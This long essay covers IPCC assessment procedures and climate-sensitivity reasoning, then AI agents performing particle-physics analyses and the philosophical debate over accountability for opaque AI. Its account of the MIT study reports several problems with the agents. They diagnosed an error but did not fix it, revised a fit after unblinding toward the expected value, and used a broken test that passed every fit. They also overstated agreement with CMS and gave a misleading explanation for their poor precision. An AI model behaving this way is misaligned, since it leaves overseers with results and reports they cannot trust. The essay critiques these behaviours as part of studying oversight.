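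Governments try to influence the reports well before the last meeting. *Governmental approval* describes how some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", because oil producers wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change. According to *Politics of approval*, the struggle is most visible when delegates approve the summary, because its sentences later appear in ministers' speeches and in negotiations. In 2014, governments removed graphs that grouped countries by income from the summary of a report on cutting emissions. The graphs stayed in the full report, where far fewer people would see them.

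Unlike a physics collaboration, the IPCC has to negotiate the wording of its summary with governments that may have a financial interest in the result. But chapter authors attend the approval meeting and can object to any sentence their chapters don't support, so governments find it easier to weaken or delete a finding than to insert a false one. Approval also makes it hard for a government to dismiss the summary later. The approved summary resembles the group belief that Gilbert and Wray describe, in which members jointly stand by a claim whatever they think in private. A delegate's consent is therefore poor evidence that a sentence is true, and readers who want evidence have to go back to the chapters.

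### Confidence and likelihood

The authors come from many fields, and "probably" could mean different things to an oceanographer and an economist. The IPCC therefore gives them two scales. For confidence, they rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement in the literature as low, medium or high, then combine these ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high. Evidence is generally more robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion.

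When the authors can put a probability on a finding, they use the likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence and likelihood scales measure different things, so authors can have high confidence that something is unlikely, and "medium confidence" does not mean a 50% chance. The likelihood ranges overlap, so an event with a probability of 95% is both likely and very likely.

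The IPCC has no formula for turning a body of papers into "high confidence", so two author teams could reasonably disagree. By contrast, a physicist who reports five sigma has calculated a p-value, and another physicist with the same data and assumptions should get the same number. Agreement in the literature can also mislead. Ten papers that use the same temperature record may agree because they share its errors, just as one bad calibration could have affected all the Event Horizon Telescope's imaging teams. Readers may misunderstand the IPCC's terms too, as the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found in 2009 when people often took "very likely" to mean a probability well below the IPCC's threshold of 90%.

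### How the authors reached three degrees

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. In 1979 an American committee put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and the IPCC still gave that as the likely range in 2013. In 2021, the IPCC's Working Group I narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

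One line of evidence comes from working out the physics piece by piece. Doubling carbon dioxide traps an extra 3.93 watts per square metre. For each degree of warming, the Earth radiates 3.22 watts more to space, which would soon restore the balance if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and this cancels 1.30 of those watts after allowing for changes in temperature with height. Melting snow and ice cancel another 0.35 and changes in clouds 0.42, while some small effects add back 0.01. So

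net loss per degree = 3.22 − 1.30 − 0.35 − 0.42 + 0.01 = 1.16

sensitivity = 3.93 / 1.16 ≈ 3.4°C

Different specialists supply each of these numbers, and the one for clouds is the least certain. The authors thought it very likely to lie between −0.10 and 0.94. With everything else unchanged, the low end gives a sensitivity of 2.3°C and the high end 6.1°C. The result is lopsided because the uncertain quantity is in the denominator, which makes high values hard to exclude by this method.

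The thermometer record gives a second estimate. By 2006–2019 the surface was 1.03°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. Human activity and natural causes together had added 2.20 watts per square metre, and the Earth was still absorbing 0.59 more than it lost. The warming so far has therefore offset 1.61 watts, and

sensitivity = 3.93 × 1.03 / (2.20 − 0.59) ≈ 2.5°C

This estimate is probably too low. The oceans have so far warmed in a pattern that favours clouds which reflect sunlight, and climate scientists expect that pattern to change. Allowing for that change could raise the estimate to about 3.5°C.

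Past climates provide a third line of evidence. If the sensitivity were 6°C, for example, the last ice age should have been much colder than ice cores and ocean sediments suggest. The authors also used relationships that hold across many climate models between a model's sensitivity and something measurable today.

Each line of evidence leaves a wide range, but an extreme value would require errors in several of them at once in the same direction, so the combined range can be narrower than any single one. This argument depends on the lines being reasonably independent. They aren't completely independent, because the first two both use the 3.93 watts and scientists use climate models to interpret most of them.

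The authors built this reasoning on a long 2020 review in which Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues combined the evidence mathematically and estimated a two-in-three chance that the sensitivity lay between 2.6 and 3.9°C. Piers Forster, who helped coordinate the IPCC chapter, was one of those colleagues. IPCC authors mostly assess other people's work, but the people best qualified to assess a field have usually contributed to it, so the chapter's other authors and its reviewers have to watch for anyone favouring their own results.

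As with the Higgs boson, a reader can follow the sensitivity argument in outline without being able to check the value for clouds. An ice-core specialist on the author team would be in much the same position. She could explain why past climates make a sensitivity of 6°C implausible, but would have to trust her colleagues about the satellite data.

### Glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In 2007, Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change, published a chapter on Asia that said Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, perhaps sooner, if warming continued at the current rate. This was badly wrong. A glacier averaging 100 metres thick would have had to lose about 3.6 metres a year to vanish by then, and typical losses were well under one metre.

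The chapter cited a 2005 report by WWF, a conservation charity, which had taken the date from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*. The article relied on remarks by an Indian glaciologist, not on a published calculation. The IPCC chapter added that the glaciers' area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. Those figures seem to come from a 1996 study of all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, which gave the year as 2350. The remaining 100,000 square kilometres also contradicted the chapter's previous sentence, which predicted that the glaciers would disappear.

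A non-specialist could have spotted the contradiction, and reviewers did raise doubts. The Japanese government asked how certain the claim was. The authors replied that they had made appropriate revisions, but the date remained, and the review editors let it through. Glaciologists who could have recognised the mistake at once were working on the same assessment, but in a separate group, Working Group I, whose report did not contain the claim. One of them, Georg Kaser, later said that he had warned colleagues in 2006.

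The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010. According to Hicks and Ward, it then invited the InterAcademy Council, a body of leading national science academies, to review its procedures. The council concluded in August that the process had worked well overall, but that the authors had not properly considered some comments on the glacier passage. It recommended that review editors use their authority more firmly and that the IPCC be stricter about sources that had not been peer-reviewed. It also criticised Working Group II for expressing high confidence in some claims with little evidence.

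The IPCC created an executive committee that could act between meetings, adopted a policy on conflicts of interest and issued common guidance on uncertainty. In November 2011, it also revised its rules on reviewing reports and approving summaries (IPCC, 2011). Its procedures now include a protocol for possible errors, so someone who finds a mistake knows where to send it and who must respond. Review editors must ensure that genuine controversies appear in the text (IPCC, 2024).

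These reforms are sensible, but most of them depend on people being thorough. A tired author can still answer the four-hundredth comment with a polite stock reply. The glacier claim also never reached the summary for policymakers, so it did not receive the most intensive scrutiny in the process.

### Can agreement hide a danger?

The glacier chapter exaggerated a risk, but Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's search for agreement can also make risks look smaller. Their main example was the 2007 assessment's projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Those figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because models could not yet predict it. A planner who looked only at the numbers could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case.

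Suppose five of ten ice experts expect an extra 30 centimetres of sea-level rise and the other five say they don't know. If the group publishes only what all ten accept, it will add nothing to the projection, even though none of them believes the extra rise will be zero. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted the IPCC to pay more attention to disagreements among experts and to evidence from outside the models.

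Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired Working Group I, and several colleagues replied in 2008 that the report had been open about the gap. The summary did warn that larger values were possible, that faster ice flow might add 10 to 20 centimetres, and that scientists understood the process too poorly to give an upper limit. These warnings are a good answer to any suggestion of concealment but a weaker defence of the presentation, because people copy a number more readily than the warning beside it.

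The IPCC has since moved closer to its critics' position. Its 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, and added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. Authors working by consensus can therefore report a poorly understood danger if they agree to describe what they don't know. Governments must also approve the description, and some may prefer a calmer summary.

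### Climate models that nobody can take apart

IPCC authors rely heavily on climate models, programs that simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, to project future climate. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, one of the philosophers who doubted that anyone could answer for a whole scientific paper, argued in *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010) that nobody can trace such a model's errors to its parts.

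A global model typically divides the atmosphere into boxes tens of kilometres or more across. Clouds are smaller than that, so programmers use approximate rules for how much cloud each box contains, and adjust the rules until the whole model gives a realistic climate. Suppose the ocean component is slightly too cold, and someone compensates by making the clouds reflect less sunlight. The model now gives the right temperature. Years later, another team installs a better ocean component, and the model becomes too warm because of the earlier cloud adjustment, though the new ocean component appears to be at fault.

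Real models contain many such adjustments, some of them made by people who have left. The components also exchange heat and water throughout the run, so one that performs well alone may perform badly when coupled to the others. Lenhard and Winsberg concluded that scientists can't determine which parts of a model are responsible for its successes or failures. They expected laboratories' models to remain different, because each laboratory had built on its own early choices.

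Even if every component of a climate model had a specialist who understood it thoroughly, those specialists together might still be unable to explain why the model was wrong. This is a more serious problem than a shortage of experts, and having a named person answer for each part would not solve it. CMS, by contrast, can test its photon energies separately from the rest of the analysis, so the calibrators can answer for that part.

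Modellers can sometimes find a large fault in a climate model, especially when they have an independent test such as an ice age, but small faults that cancel each other are much harder to find. Many models in the latest generation had surprisingly high climate sensitivities, with the full set ranging from 1.8 to 5.6°C. In 2020, Mark Zelinka and colleagues traced much of the increase to clouds outside the tropics. Scientists working on one American model found that it made the last ice age far too cold, and they reduced its sensitivity from about 6°C to about 4°C by correcting how it handled ice in clouds.

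The IPCC took some account of this by not treating the sensitivities that the models produced as a separate line of evidence. It therefore avoided simply averaging in the implausibly high ones.

### The seventh assessment and its rules on AI

In December 2026, governments still had not agreed when to publish the seventh assessment. Their October meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to fail, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). They disagree about whether all three working groups should finish before governments review their progress on climate change at the end of 2028. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four options. Two would deliver every report by October 2028, and the slowest would take until July 2029.

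According to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo*, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia opposed having the reports ready for the review. Kenya, with China's support, wanted more time so that scientists from developing countries could take part, while the European Union and small island states wanted no delay. Both concerns affect the quality of the assessment, because a report is of little use if it arrives after the decision, and rushing it may leave out the people who know a region best.

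At a resumed online session in early December, the IPCC agreed a budget for 2027 and postponed the decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, accepted that work could continue but called the IPCC's optimistic announcement "misleading", according to Carbon Brief. The scientists have kept working. In October, the groups on physical science and on adaptation were preparing for the review of their first drafts, and the group on emissions was finishing its first draft, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*.

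The 664 authors face a literature that doubles every five or six years. Scientists now publish about as many climate studies in a year as the first four assessments considered in total, so AI is an attractive way to find and sort them. The IPCC's workshop briefing describes only one set of IPCC rules on AI, written for a special report on cities, which the Panel will consider in Singapore. The report's authors may use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organising data, if they document and verify the results. They should not use it to write the assessment, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. Each chapter team must declare its use of AI, support staff check the submitted text, and the authors remain fully responsible for it.

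The briefing also lists things AI "cannot" do, including judging the quality of a study and assigning levels of confidence, and calls these limits inherent in how the systems work. It offers little evidence that the limits are permanent. It mentions research in which general-purpose language models were overconfident, but also acknowledges that new capabilities appear every month. A stronger reason for caution is its warning that authors short of time might accept a program's output by default. The chapter team had a human reviewer's question about the glacier paragraph and still didn't resolve it.

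The University of Reading, which hosted the workshops in February 2026, says they produced recommendations for the IPCC. One question in the briefing was whether to adopt mandatory standards for every report. In March, the IPCC postponed the review of its general principles and procedures to later sessions.

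## How much of a physics analysis can AI agents now do?

The IPCC's draft rules would bar authors from using AI to draw scientific conclusions. Some particle physicists, by contrast, have given AI agents a whole analysis, from choosing the events to writing the paper. Particle physics has used machine learning for decades, but mostly for narrower jobs.

### Machine learning inside the experiments

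CERN dates its use of AI back to 1987. One use today is choosing which events to keep. Swissinfo's *At CERN, AI will drive future discoveries* describes AI doing this in real time among 40 million collisions a second. That figure probably counts the times two bunches of protons cross. One crossing can contain many collisions, so other counts run to hundreds of millions a second. Another use is identifying particles, which ALICE, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, now does with machine learning for tracks in one of its main detectors, according to the programme of CERN's *AI RCS Strategy Workshop*.

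On 15 October 2026, CERN and the French company Mistral AI announced a broader plan. They want to train a model called Flare on billions of simulated collisions and use it to replace some of the specialised algorithms that now reconstruct and identify particles, as CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports. They also hope it will detect unexpected signals and help design future detectors, according to Alliancy's *Le CERN et Mistral AI s’allient pour entraîner une IA*. So far they have signed only a statement of intent and have given no timetable, budget or experimental results.

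CERN says Flare would be the first foundation model for collider physics. Developers train a foundation model on one task and then adapt it to others. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025) applies the term only if the initial training improves the model's performance on the later task. CERN's claim is doubtful because Moneta's *Foundation Models for High Energy Physics* (2026) lists several earlier models, and Wuchterl's *Large Physics Model* (2025) had already presented a similar CERN project using CMS data.

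Replacing several algorithms with one model could make faults harder to isolate. At present, one group can test how the software finds photons while another tests how it finds muons, but a fault in a shared model could affect both. A model trained on simulated collisions may also learn the simulation's mistakes, so physicists would still have to check it against real Z bosons. Wuchterl's project proposed to avoid learning those mistakes, at least for sprays of particles, by training on unlabelled data.

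### An analysis from a short prompt

While Flare would do the work of reconstruction software, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, tried to automate the work of the analysts who use that software. The group, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. They asked it to make five measurements with ALEPH's archived data and one with CMS's public data from 2012.

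Each task began with a short prompt saying what to measure and where to find the data. The agents then went through these steps:

1. They read earlier papers and wrote a strategy, including which data to keep hidden.
2. They explored the data, selected events and tested their estimates of the background.
3. They worked out the uncertainties and tried the fit on artificial data.
4. They ran the analysis on a random 10% of the real data and drafted an analysis note.
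5. A physicist received a summary and could approve unblinding, ask for changes or stop the analysis.
6. After approval, the agents analysed all the data and finished the note.

Earlier systems left less to the agents. In 2025, Gendreau-Distler and colleagues automated a measurement of Higgs decays to two photons, but they fixed the sequence of steps in advance.

A coordinating agent assigned work to other agents, each of which started with no memory of what the others had done. The agents could pass on only what they put in files. The Glasgow physicists learned about greasing a thread by spending a week beside Checkhov, but nobody can teach these agents that way. The MIT group therefore wrote down much of what a supervisor would tell a new student, such as the usual order of an analysis and the standard sources of uncertainty. For the ALEPH tasks, the agents could also search 575 papers,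 conference reports and theses from the experiment.

Other agents reviewed the work. One saw only the prompt and the draft, so that it would judge the physics without relying on the system's checklists. Another had the checklists and compared the analysis with published ones. A third suggested improvements, and a fourth ran automatic tests, such as checking whether any efficiency exceeded 100%. An arbiter then decided whether the work had to be sent back, but it could not overrule warnings from the automatic tests.

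These reviewers were less independent than the members of a CMS review committee, because they all used the same model as the agents they reviewed. If the model gets a statistical method wrong, an agent may misuse the method and its reviewer may approve the mistake. Giving the reviewers separate instructions and a fresh start should make their errors less correlated with the agents' errors, but we don't know by how much, because Moreno and colleagues leave a systematic study of the review system to future work.

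The 10% sample is meant to expose serious faults before anyone sees the full result, but it can't expose subtle ones. In the Higgs analysis, the agents selected 27,240 events, of which only 71 were in the category where a signal would stand out best. A 10% sample would include about seven of those 71, and the random scatter in a count that small is nearly 40%, too large to show whether the background estimate was 20% too high.

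The blinding also had a limit that a larger sample could not fix. The agents were mostly repeating old measurements, and the papers they searched presumably contained the published answers, so they could know what result to expect even with the data hidden.

### Eight agreements out of nine

The agents' results include nine numbers that physicists can compare with published values.

| Quantity | Published | Agents | Difference, in standard deviations | Agents' uncertainty ÷ published uncertainty |
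|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z mass (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6 | 13 |
| Z width (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | −3.4 | 2.9 |
| Peak cross section for Z decays to quarks (nanobarns) | 41.56 ± 0.06 | 42.5 ± 0.7 | +1.3 | 12 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | −0.7 | 21 |
| Bottom quarks' share of Z decays to quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | −0.1 | 16 |
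| Asymmetry in the direction of bottom quarks | 0.093 ± 0.005 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | −0.9 | 4.9 |
| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.237 ± 0.005 | +0.8 | 5.2 |
| Strong coupling | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6 | 22 |
| Higgs decays to taus, relative to theory | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 | 2.8 |

Most of the published values come from the experiment whose data the agents used. But the neutrino number is a combination from LEP and the strong coupling is a world average, so the comparison in the last column is tougher for the agents in those two rows.

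Eight of the nine are within two standard deviations, which is good evidence that the agents can put together a working analysis. It is weaker evidence that they did each analysis well, because a measurement with a large enough uncertainty will agree with almost any value. The agents' value for the strong coupling is 10% too low, but its uncertainty is nearly 20%. The physicists who revived the data from JADE, an older experiment, measured the coupling with an uncertainty of about 0.005. Calibrating CMS's photons with the agents' Z mass would add about 0.055 GeV to the uncertainty in the Higgs mass, compared with 0.003 GeV from the Z mass that CMS actually uses.

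The disagreement is in the Z width. LEP's physicists measured the width by running the collider at energies on either side of the Z mass M and recording how quickly the rate of collisions producing a Z fell away. Ignoring several corrections, the rate at energy E is proportional to

1 / [(E − M)² + Γ²/4]

where Γ is the width. With the published width, the rate 2 GeV from the peak is 28.0% of the rate at the peak. With the agents' width it is 27.3%. So the agents could have got their answer by missing only about 2.6% of the events away from the peak without correcting for the loss.

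In their note, the agents traced the error to this kind of fault, a selection efficiency that changed with energy and that they had not fully corrected, but they did not fix it. Moreno and colleagues call this pattern of "correct diagnosis but deferred treatment" the most characteristic feature of the agents' work. A supervisor would send a student back to finish the job, but the system cannot make the agents start a second study as large as the first.

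### A fit that changed after unblinding

In the Higgs analysis, the agents measured how often Higgs bosons decayed to two taus, which are heavier relatives of the electron and muon. The result is a ratio to the rate that theory predicts, so 1 would match the theory and 0 would mean no such decays.

The first fit to the full data gave a Higgs result of 0.34 ± 1.20. The agents had allowed the background from top quarks to vary by an arbitrary 35% in either direction. They had measured this background in a separate set of events, but hadn't included that measurement in the fit. When they did, the fit gave about 35% fewer top-quark events than the simulation predicted, with an uncertainty of 12%, and the Higgs result rose to 1.20 ± 1.13.

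The correction was sensible, since a measurement is better than an arbitrary guess. But the agents made it after seeing the result, and it moved the result towards the value everybody expected. The first result was already compatible with 1, so it gave no strong reason to suspect a mistake. We can't tell whether the agents would have revisited the background if the first fit had given 1.20. In a collaboration, the analysts would have to disclose such a change. The abstract of the agents' paper gives only the second result.

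The physicist approved unblinding while the arbitrary figure was still in the fit, after the AI reviewers had passed it. The approval checklist included whether the background model had passed its tests, but neither the reviewers nor the physicist stopped the analysis over this part of the model.

The agents wrote that their final value "lands directly on" the CMS result, though with an uncertainty of 1.13, it would also be compatible with no Higgs decays to taus. They attributed the poor precision to using one kind of decay and only part of the 2012 data. But the CMS value in the table uses the same kind of decay, and the agents' breakdown puts the statistical uncertainty at 0.23 and the systematic at 1.10. A shortage of collisions is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Moreno and colleagues estimate that with as much data and simulation as CMS had, and equally precise systematics,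 the agents' method would reach about ±0.65, compared with ±0.41 for CMS.

A second version of the fit, in CMS's own statistical software, reproduced the first in detail. That makes a bug in the fitting program unlikely, but both versions used the same estimates of signal and background, so both would give the wrong answer if those estimates were wrong.

### A test that every fit passed

The agents also used a goodness-of-fit test to check whether their model described the data. The test gives the probability that a correct model would match the data at least as badly as theirs did. For correct models, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

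The agents' first version of the test gave about 0.99 for every fit. Such scores should cause alarm, even though they look excellent, because if the test worked, three unrelated fits would all score 0.99 or more only once in a million tries. The agents had implemented the test wrongly, and they eventually replaced it with a standard version, which gave 0.065. A correct model would score that low about one time in 15, so the fit narrowly passed.

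A faulty test like this can get past several layers of review at once, because reviewers tend to read its output instead of repeating the calculation. Moreno and colleagues include a warning for very bad fits in their list of automatic warnings, but none for suspiciously good ones. Such a warning would be easy to add, but the next broken test is harder to anticipate, and the MIT group sensibly advise human reviewers to examine the tools as well as the results.

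### The first measurement of its kind

One of the ALEPH tasks had no published answer. A quark flying out of a collision emits other particles, and physicists can plot the angle and momentum of each emission on a map called the Lund plane. The agents found an average of 4.75 ± 0.22 emissions. Moreno and colleagues believe this is the first measurement of the Lund plane in collisions of electrons and their antiparticles, and the first new particle physics measurement that an AI agent has made autonomously. They present the result as a candidate for other physicists to check.

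In the first draft, the agents claimed that the data ruled out the standard simulation programs with high significance. One of the AI reviewers found that they had treated related uncertainties too simply, and the final version omits the claim. But nobody could check the largest systematic uncertainty, about 3%, against a second simulation, because ALEPH's archive has only one that includes the full detector.

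"Autonomously" needs some qualification. The physicists chose the measurement and told the agents that it would be the first of its kind. The prompt also specified the algorithm for grouping particles and the two quantities to plot. Another physicist, Yen-Jie Lee, had supplied the ALEPH data in a prepared form. In all six tasks, the agents started with events that other people had recorded, reconstructed and largely calibrated. The agents took over the last stage of the work and depended on the earlier stages as much as any human analyst does.

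### One run each

The system runs on a subscription costing about $200 a month, and an analysis takes roughly ten hours, including waiting for usage limits to reset. The MIT group separately recorded the time people spent on review and revision after unblinding, so human involvement didn't always end with a single approval.

They repeated the Higgs analysis once with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and once with Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. All three results were compatible with the theory, but Fable 5's best value was negative. Since all three analyses used the same released data, differences in how they selected and analysed it probably explain much of the spread. A single run per model can't show which model is better, or how much a model's answer would vary between runs. Moreno and colleagues say that the same prompt can lead to markedly different strategies.

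They also say that they did not vet the analyses to the standard of their own published work, and that experts must check any such result before treating it as science. They warn that agents can leave out an uncertainty that an experienced analyst would include, ignore instructions buried in a long text, and produce figures that make no sense. On a quick reading, an expert typically couldn't tell the reports from those of a junior graduate student, which is impressive but also means that a quick reading won't find the mistakes.

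The agents had some disadvantages that a collaboration could remove. Public data often lack the special calibrations used to produce the original results. Records of internal reviews would show what experienced physicists look for, but they are private.

### When physicists supervise each step

Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026, *Agentic AI*) also used agents to analyze ALEPH data, but kept physicists involved throughout. They measured thrust, which describes how closely the particles from a collision line up along a single axis. Claude and OpenAI's Codex wrote all the code. The physicists gave the agents the published ALEPH measurement, older programs and internal notes on the detector, then reviewed each piece of work and asked for changes.

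A physicist had to approve the choice of events, the main setting in the correction for detector effects, the way of combining uncertainties, the final figures and the interpretation. In their own checks of about 1.3 million selected events, the physicists noticed too many particles at one angle and traced the excess to a particular region of the detector. An automatic test could have found this only if somebody had thought to include it.

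Badea and colleagues chose this kind of collision partly because both theory and data are so precise that mistakes are easy to detect. This was less true of the MIT results, where the agents' uncertainty on the bottom quarks' share of decays was 11%, compared with ALEPH's 0.6%, so quite a large error could go unnoticed.

In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to reproduce a published study of quantum entanglement at a proposed collider, using 200,000 simulated events. The agent wrote and ran most of the software, while people set the goal, authorised the large simulations and judged whether its explanations made physical sense. Its four main results were within 2% of the published ones. These results are not independent, because each came from a subset of the events used for the one before. The researchers had told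 the agent not to use the published numbers as targets, but it could still have looked them up.

They then asked it why the simulated detector changed the measure of entanglement by 0.083 ± 0.036, a question with no published answer. The agent broke the simulation into stages and found that the largest change, 0.043 ± 0.019, came from a rule that rejects muons with too much other activity nearby. It first tried to describe that activity using reconstructed sprays of particles. A check showed that those sprays included the muon itself, so the agent switched to the directions of the original quarks. It eventually linked the effect to muons that travelled close to the quarks and to radiation from the muons.

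This is closer to research than repeating a known measurement, because the agent had to propose explanations and reject one that didn't work. However, the statistical evidence is modest, at a little over two standard deviations, and the detector was simulated, so the agent didn't have to deal with hardware faults such as loose cables. Gao and colleagues did not record how much time people spent on the project, so they don't claim that the agent saved any.

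Controlled tests would give a better idea of how reliable agents are than a handful of demonstrations. In Collider-Bench, which Darius Faroughy and colleagues introduced in 2026, agents rebuild published searches from the Large Hadron Collider in simulation and are scored on their predictions of the number of signal events. According to Moreno and colleagues, no agent reliably beat the benchmark's baseline of a physicist working with the AI. The test covers only part of an analysis and uses no real collisions, so an agent could do well on it and still miss a fault in a detector.

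## Do AI contributors break the rule that someone accountable understands every part?

When AI agents repeated ALEPH's measurement of the Z width, they got it wrong, wrote down the probable cause and didn't fix it. A student who did that would have to explain herself to her supervisor, but there is little point in reprimanding an agent. Big science seems to follow the rule that a named human understands and answers for every part of a result. An AI system can't be that human, so the rule fails for any part an AI does unless a person answers for it. Philosophers have been arguing about this for several years, mostly with simpler programs in mind, such as image classifiers.

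### Depending on something that nobody can trust

Koskinen makes the case that AI breaks the rule. Her argument has four premises:

1. Scientists depend on work they can't assess, so they have to trust the people who do it.
2. Trust makes sense only towards someone who can take responsibility, and who could therefore betray it.
3. A scientist may use an instrument she doesn't understand if somebody she trusts does understand it and takes responsibility for it.
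4. Some AI programs work in ways that nobody can fully understand.

It follows that scientists who use these programs depend on something they can't trust, with nobody behind it whom they could trust instead.

The fourth premise uses an idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who in 2009 called a process essentially opaque to a person if, given human limits, she could never know everything relevant about it. A physicist who doesn't understand a calorimeter's electronics can study them. But a neural network's answers depend on numbers set during training, often millions of them. Its developers can print out every number and still be unable to say how the numbers combined to produce a particular answer.

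One of Koskinen's examples is a small, round sticker in psychedelic colours, which researchers designed in 2018 to confuse image classifiers. The classifiers labelled any picture containing the sticker as a toaster, wherever the sticker was placed and whatever else the picture showed. Researchers still don't entirely understand why it works. A scientist would probably notice if her software called a seagull a toaster, but she could easily miss a more plausible mistake.

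Perhaps the scientist and her program form one extended agent, and she answers for both. Palermos and Pritchard allow this only if she can respond when something goes wrong, which she often can't do with an opaque program. The philosopher Andy Clark drops the requirement, because we don't monitor our own memories either. Koskinen replies that science doesn't accept memory as a justification. A scientist has to publish reasons that others can examine, no matter how she arrived at a claim, and an opaque program may supply none.

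### Responsible for a three-year-old

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) agrees that scientists have to trust each other. He disputes the inference that if nobody fully understands a program, nobody can take full responsibility for it. He argues that a person can take responsibility for a system without knowing everything that happens inside it, if she can design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably and follows accepted procedures.

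His first example is a three-year-old child. Parents don't know what goes on in the child's brain, which is more complex than any existing AI, but they are commonly liable for any damage the child does. This is true, but it only helps with the accountability half of the rule, because a parent can pay for a broken window without being able to defend what the child did. Koskinen drew a similar distinction in a 2024 answer that Peters quotes in *Living with Uncertainty*. She agreed that developers are morally responsible for their programs, and sometimes legally responsible too, but denied that they can vouch for how an opaque program reaches its results. Peters thinks they can to a large extent, because they choose the training data, run the tests and correct the faults.

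The other example, that researchers don't fully understand their own minds, is more troublesome for Koskinen. If responsibility required full understanding, nobody could take responsibility even for her own conclusions. Koskinen again answers that scientists can give public reasons. A calibrator may not know how she thought of a correction, but her internal note contains the measurements that support it.

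Peters replies that software can give public reasons too. He imagines a neuroradiologist who justifies a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques in one region of a brain scan, her training on thousands of scans, and her highly accurate previous diagnoses. Explanation software can highlight the part of an image that most influenced a classifier, and developers can report how they trained the classifier and how often it is right. They can also test the explanation by masking the highlighted part to see if the classifier does worse.

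The comparison works well for training and accuracy but less well for the plaques. Doctors have independent reasons to connect plaques with Alzheimer's, whereas a highlighted patch only shows what the classifier responded to. A patch that is a known sign of the disease gives doctors a reason they can check, but otherwise they have only the classifier's track record.

Scientists can sometimes avoid the problem by using a simpler, transparent model. Peters cites evidence that such models often do about as well as neural networks when the data are already organised into meaningful quantities.

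### Is a good record enough?

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, rejects the third premise. He argues that scientists who rely on an opaque program need it to be reliable and trustworthy researchers to have tested it properly, but don't need anyone to understand its inner workings. His example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, the organisers tested it on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements.

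On this view the accountable person is whoever tested the program, and she can answer only for uses that resemble her tests. Ortmann accepts this limit, since he asks that the program be reliable in a given context. But Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that scientists mostly take AlphaFold's predictions at face value and build further models on them, for example in drug discovery, where experiments come much later. A chemist can't tell from a good average record whether the program got the right shape for the spot where her drug is supposed to attach.

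Others would go further than Ortmann and say that a good record justifies trust itself. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that the case for trusting unexplainable AI because of its record is stronger than critics allow.

Both sides tend to treat AI as an instrument, but Duede (2022) questions that category in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*. We rely on an instrument partly because somebody can explain why its design makes it accurate, and on an expert partly because she can explain herself and her colleagues would notice if she were incompetent. Duede argues that neither justification fits deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, and that scientists' justification for relying on it is philosophically new.

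In one respect, AI agents fit the rule more easily than the classifiers in this debate. A classifier gives only an answer, but an agent that analyses collisions also produces code and a written analysis that physicists can read. Koskinen accepts that opacity is harmless when scientists use AI to get ideas and then justify those ideas without it. By the same reasoning, an agent's opacity could be harmless if somebody competent checked its code.

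### Four ways to use AI

Whether the rule survives depends on what people do with the AI system's output.

| Case | Who understands the part? | Who could detect an error? | Whose errors may coincide? | Who bears the consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier validated on known data | The people who tested it know how often it is right, though not why | The testers, for data like their test data | Every analysis that uses the classifier | The testers and the collaboration |
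| An agent whose work a specialist reviews | The specialist | The specialist, or another one | The agent's and the specialist's, if she relies on the agent's own checks | The specialist |
| An agent whose work only other AI systems review | Possibly nobody | The reviewing systems, or a later experiment | The agent's and the reviewers', especially if they share a model | Whoever signs the paper |
| A result that no person can follow | Nobody | A checking program, or someone who tests a prediction | Every later result that builds on it | Whoever publishes it, and everyone who relies on it |

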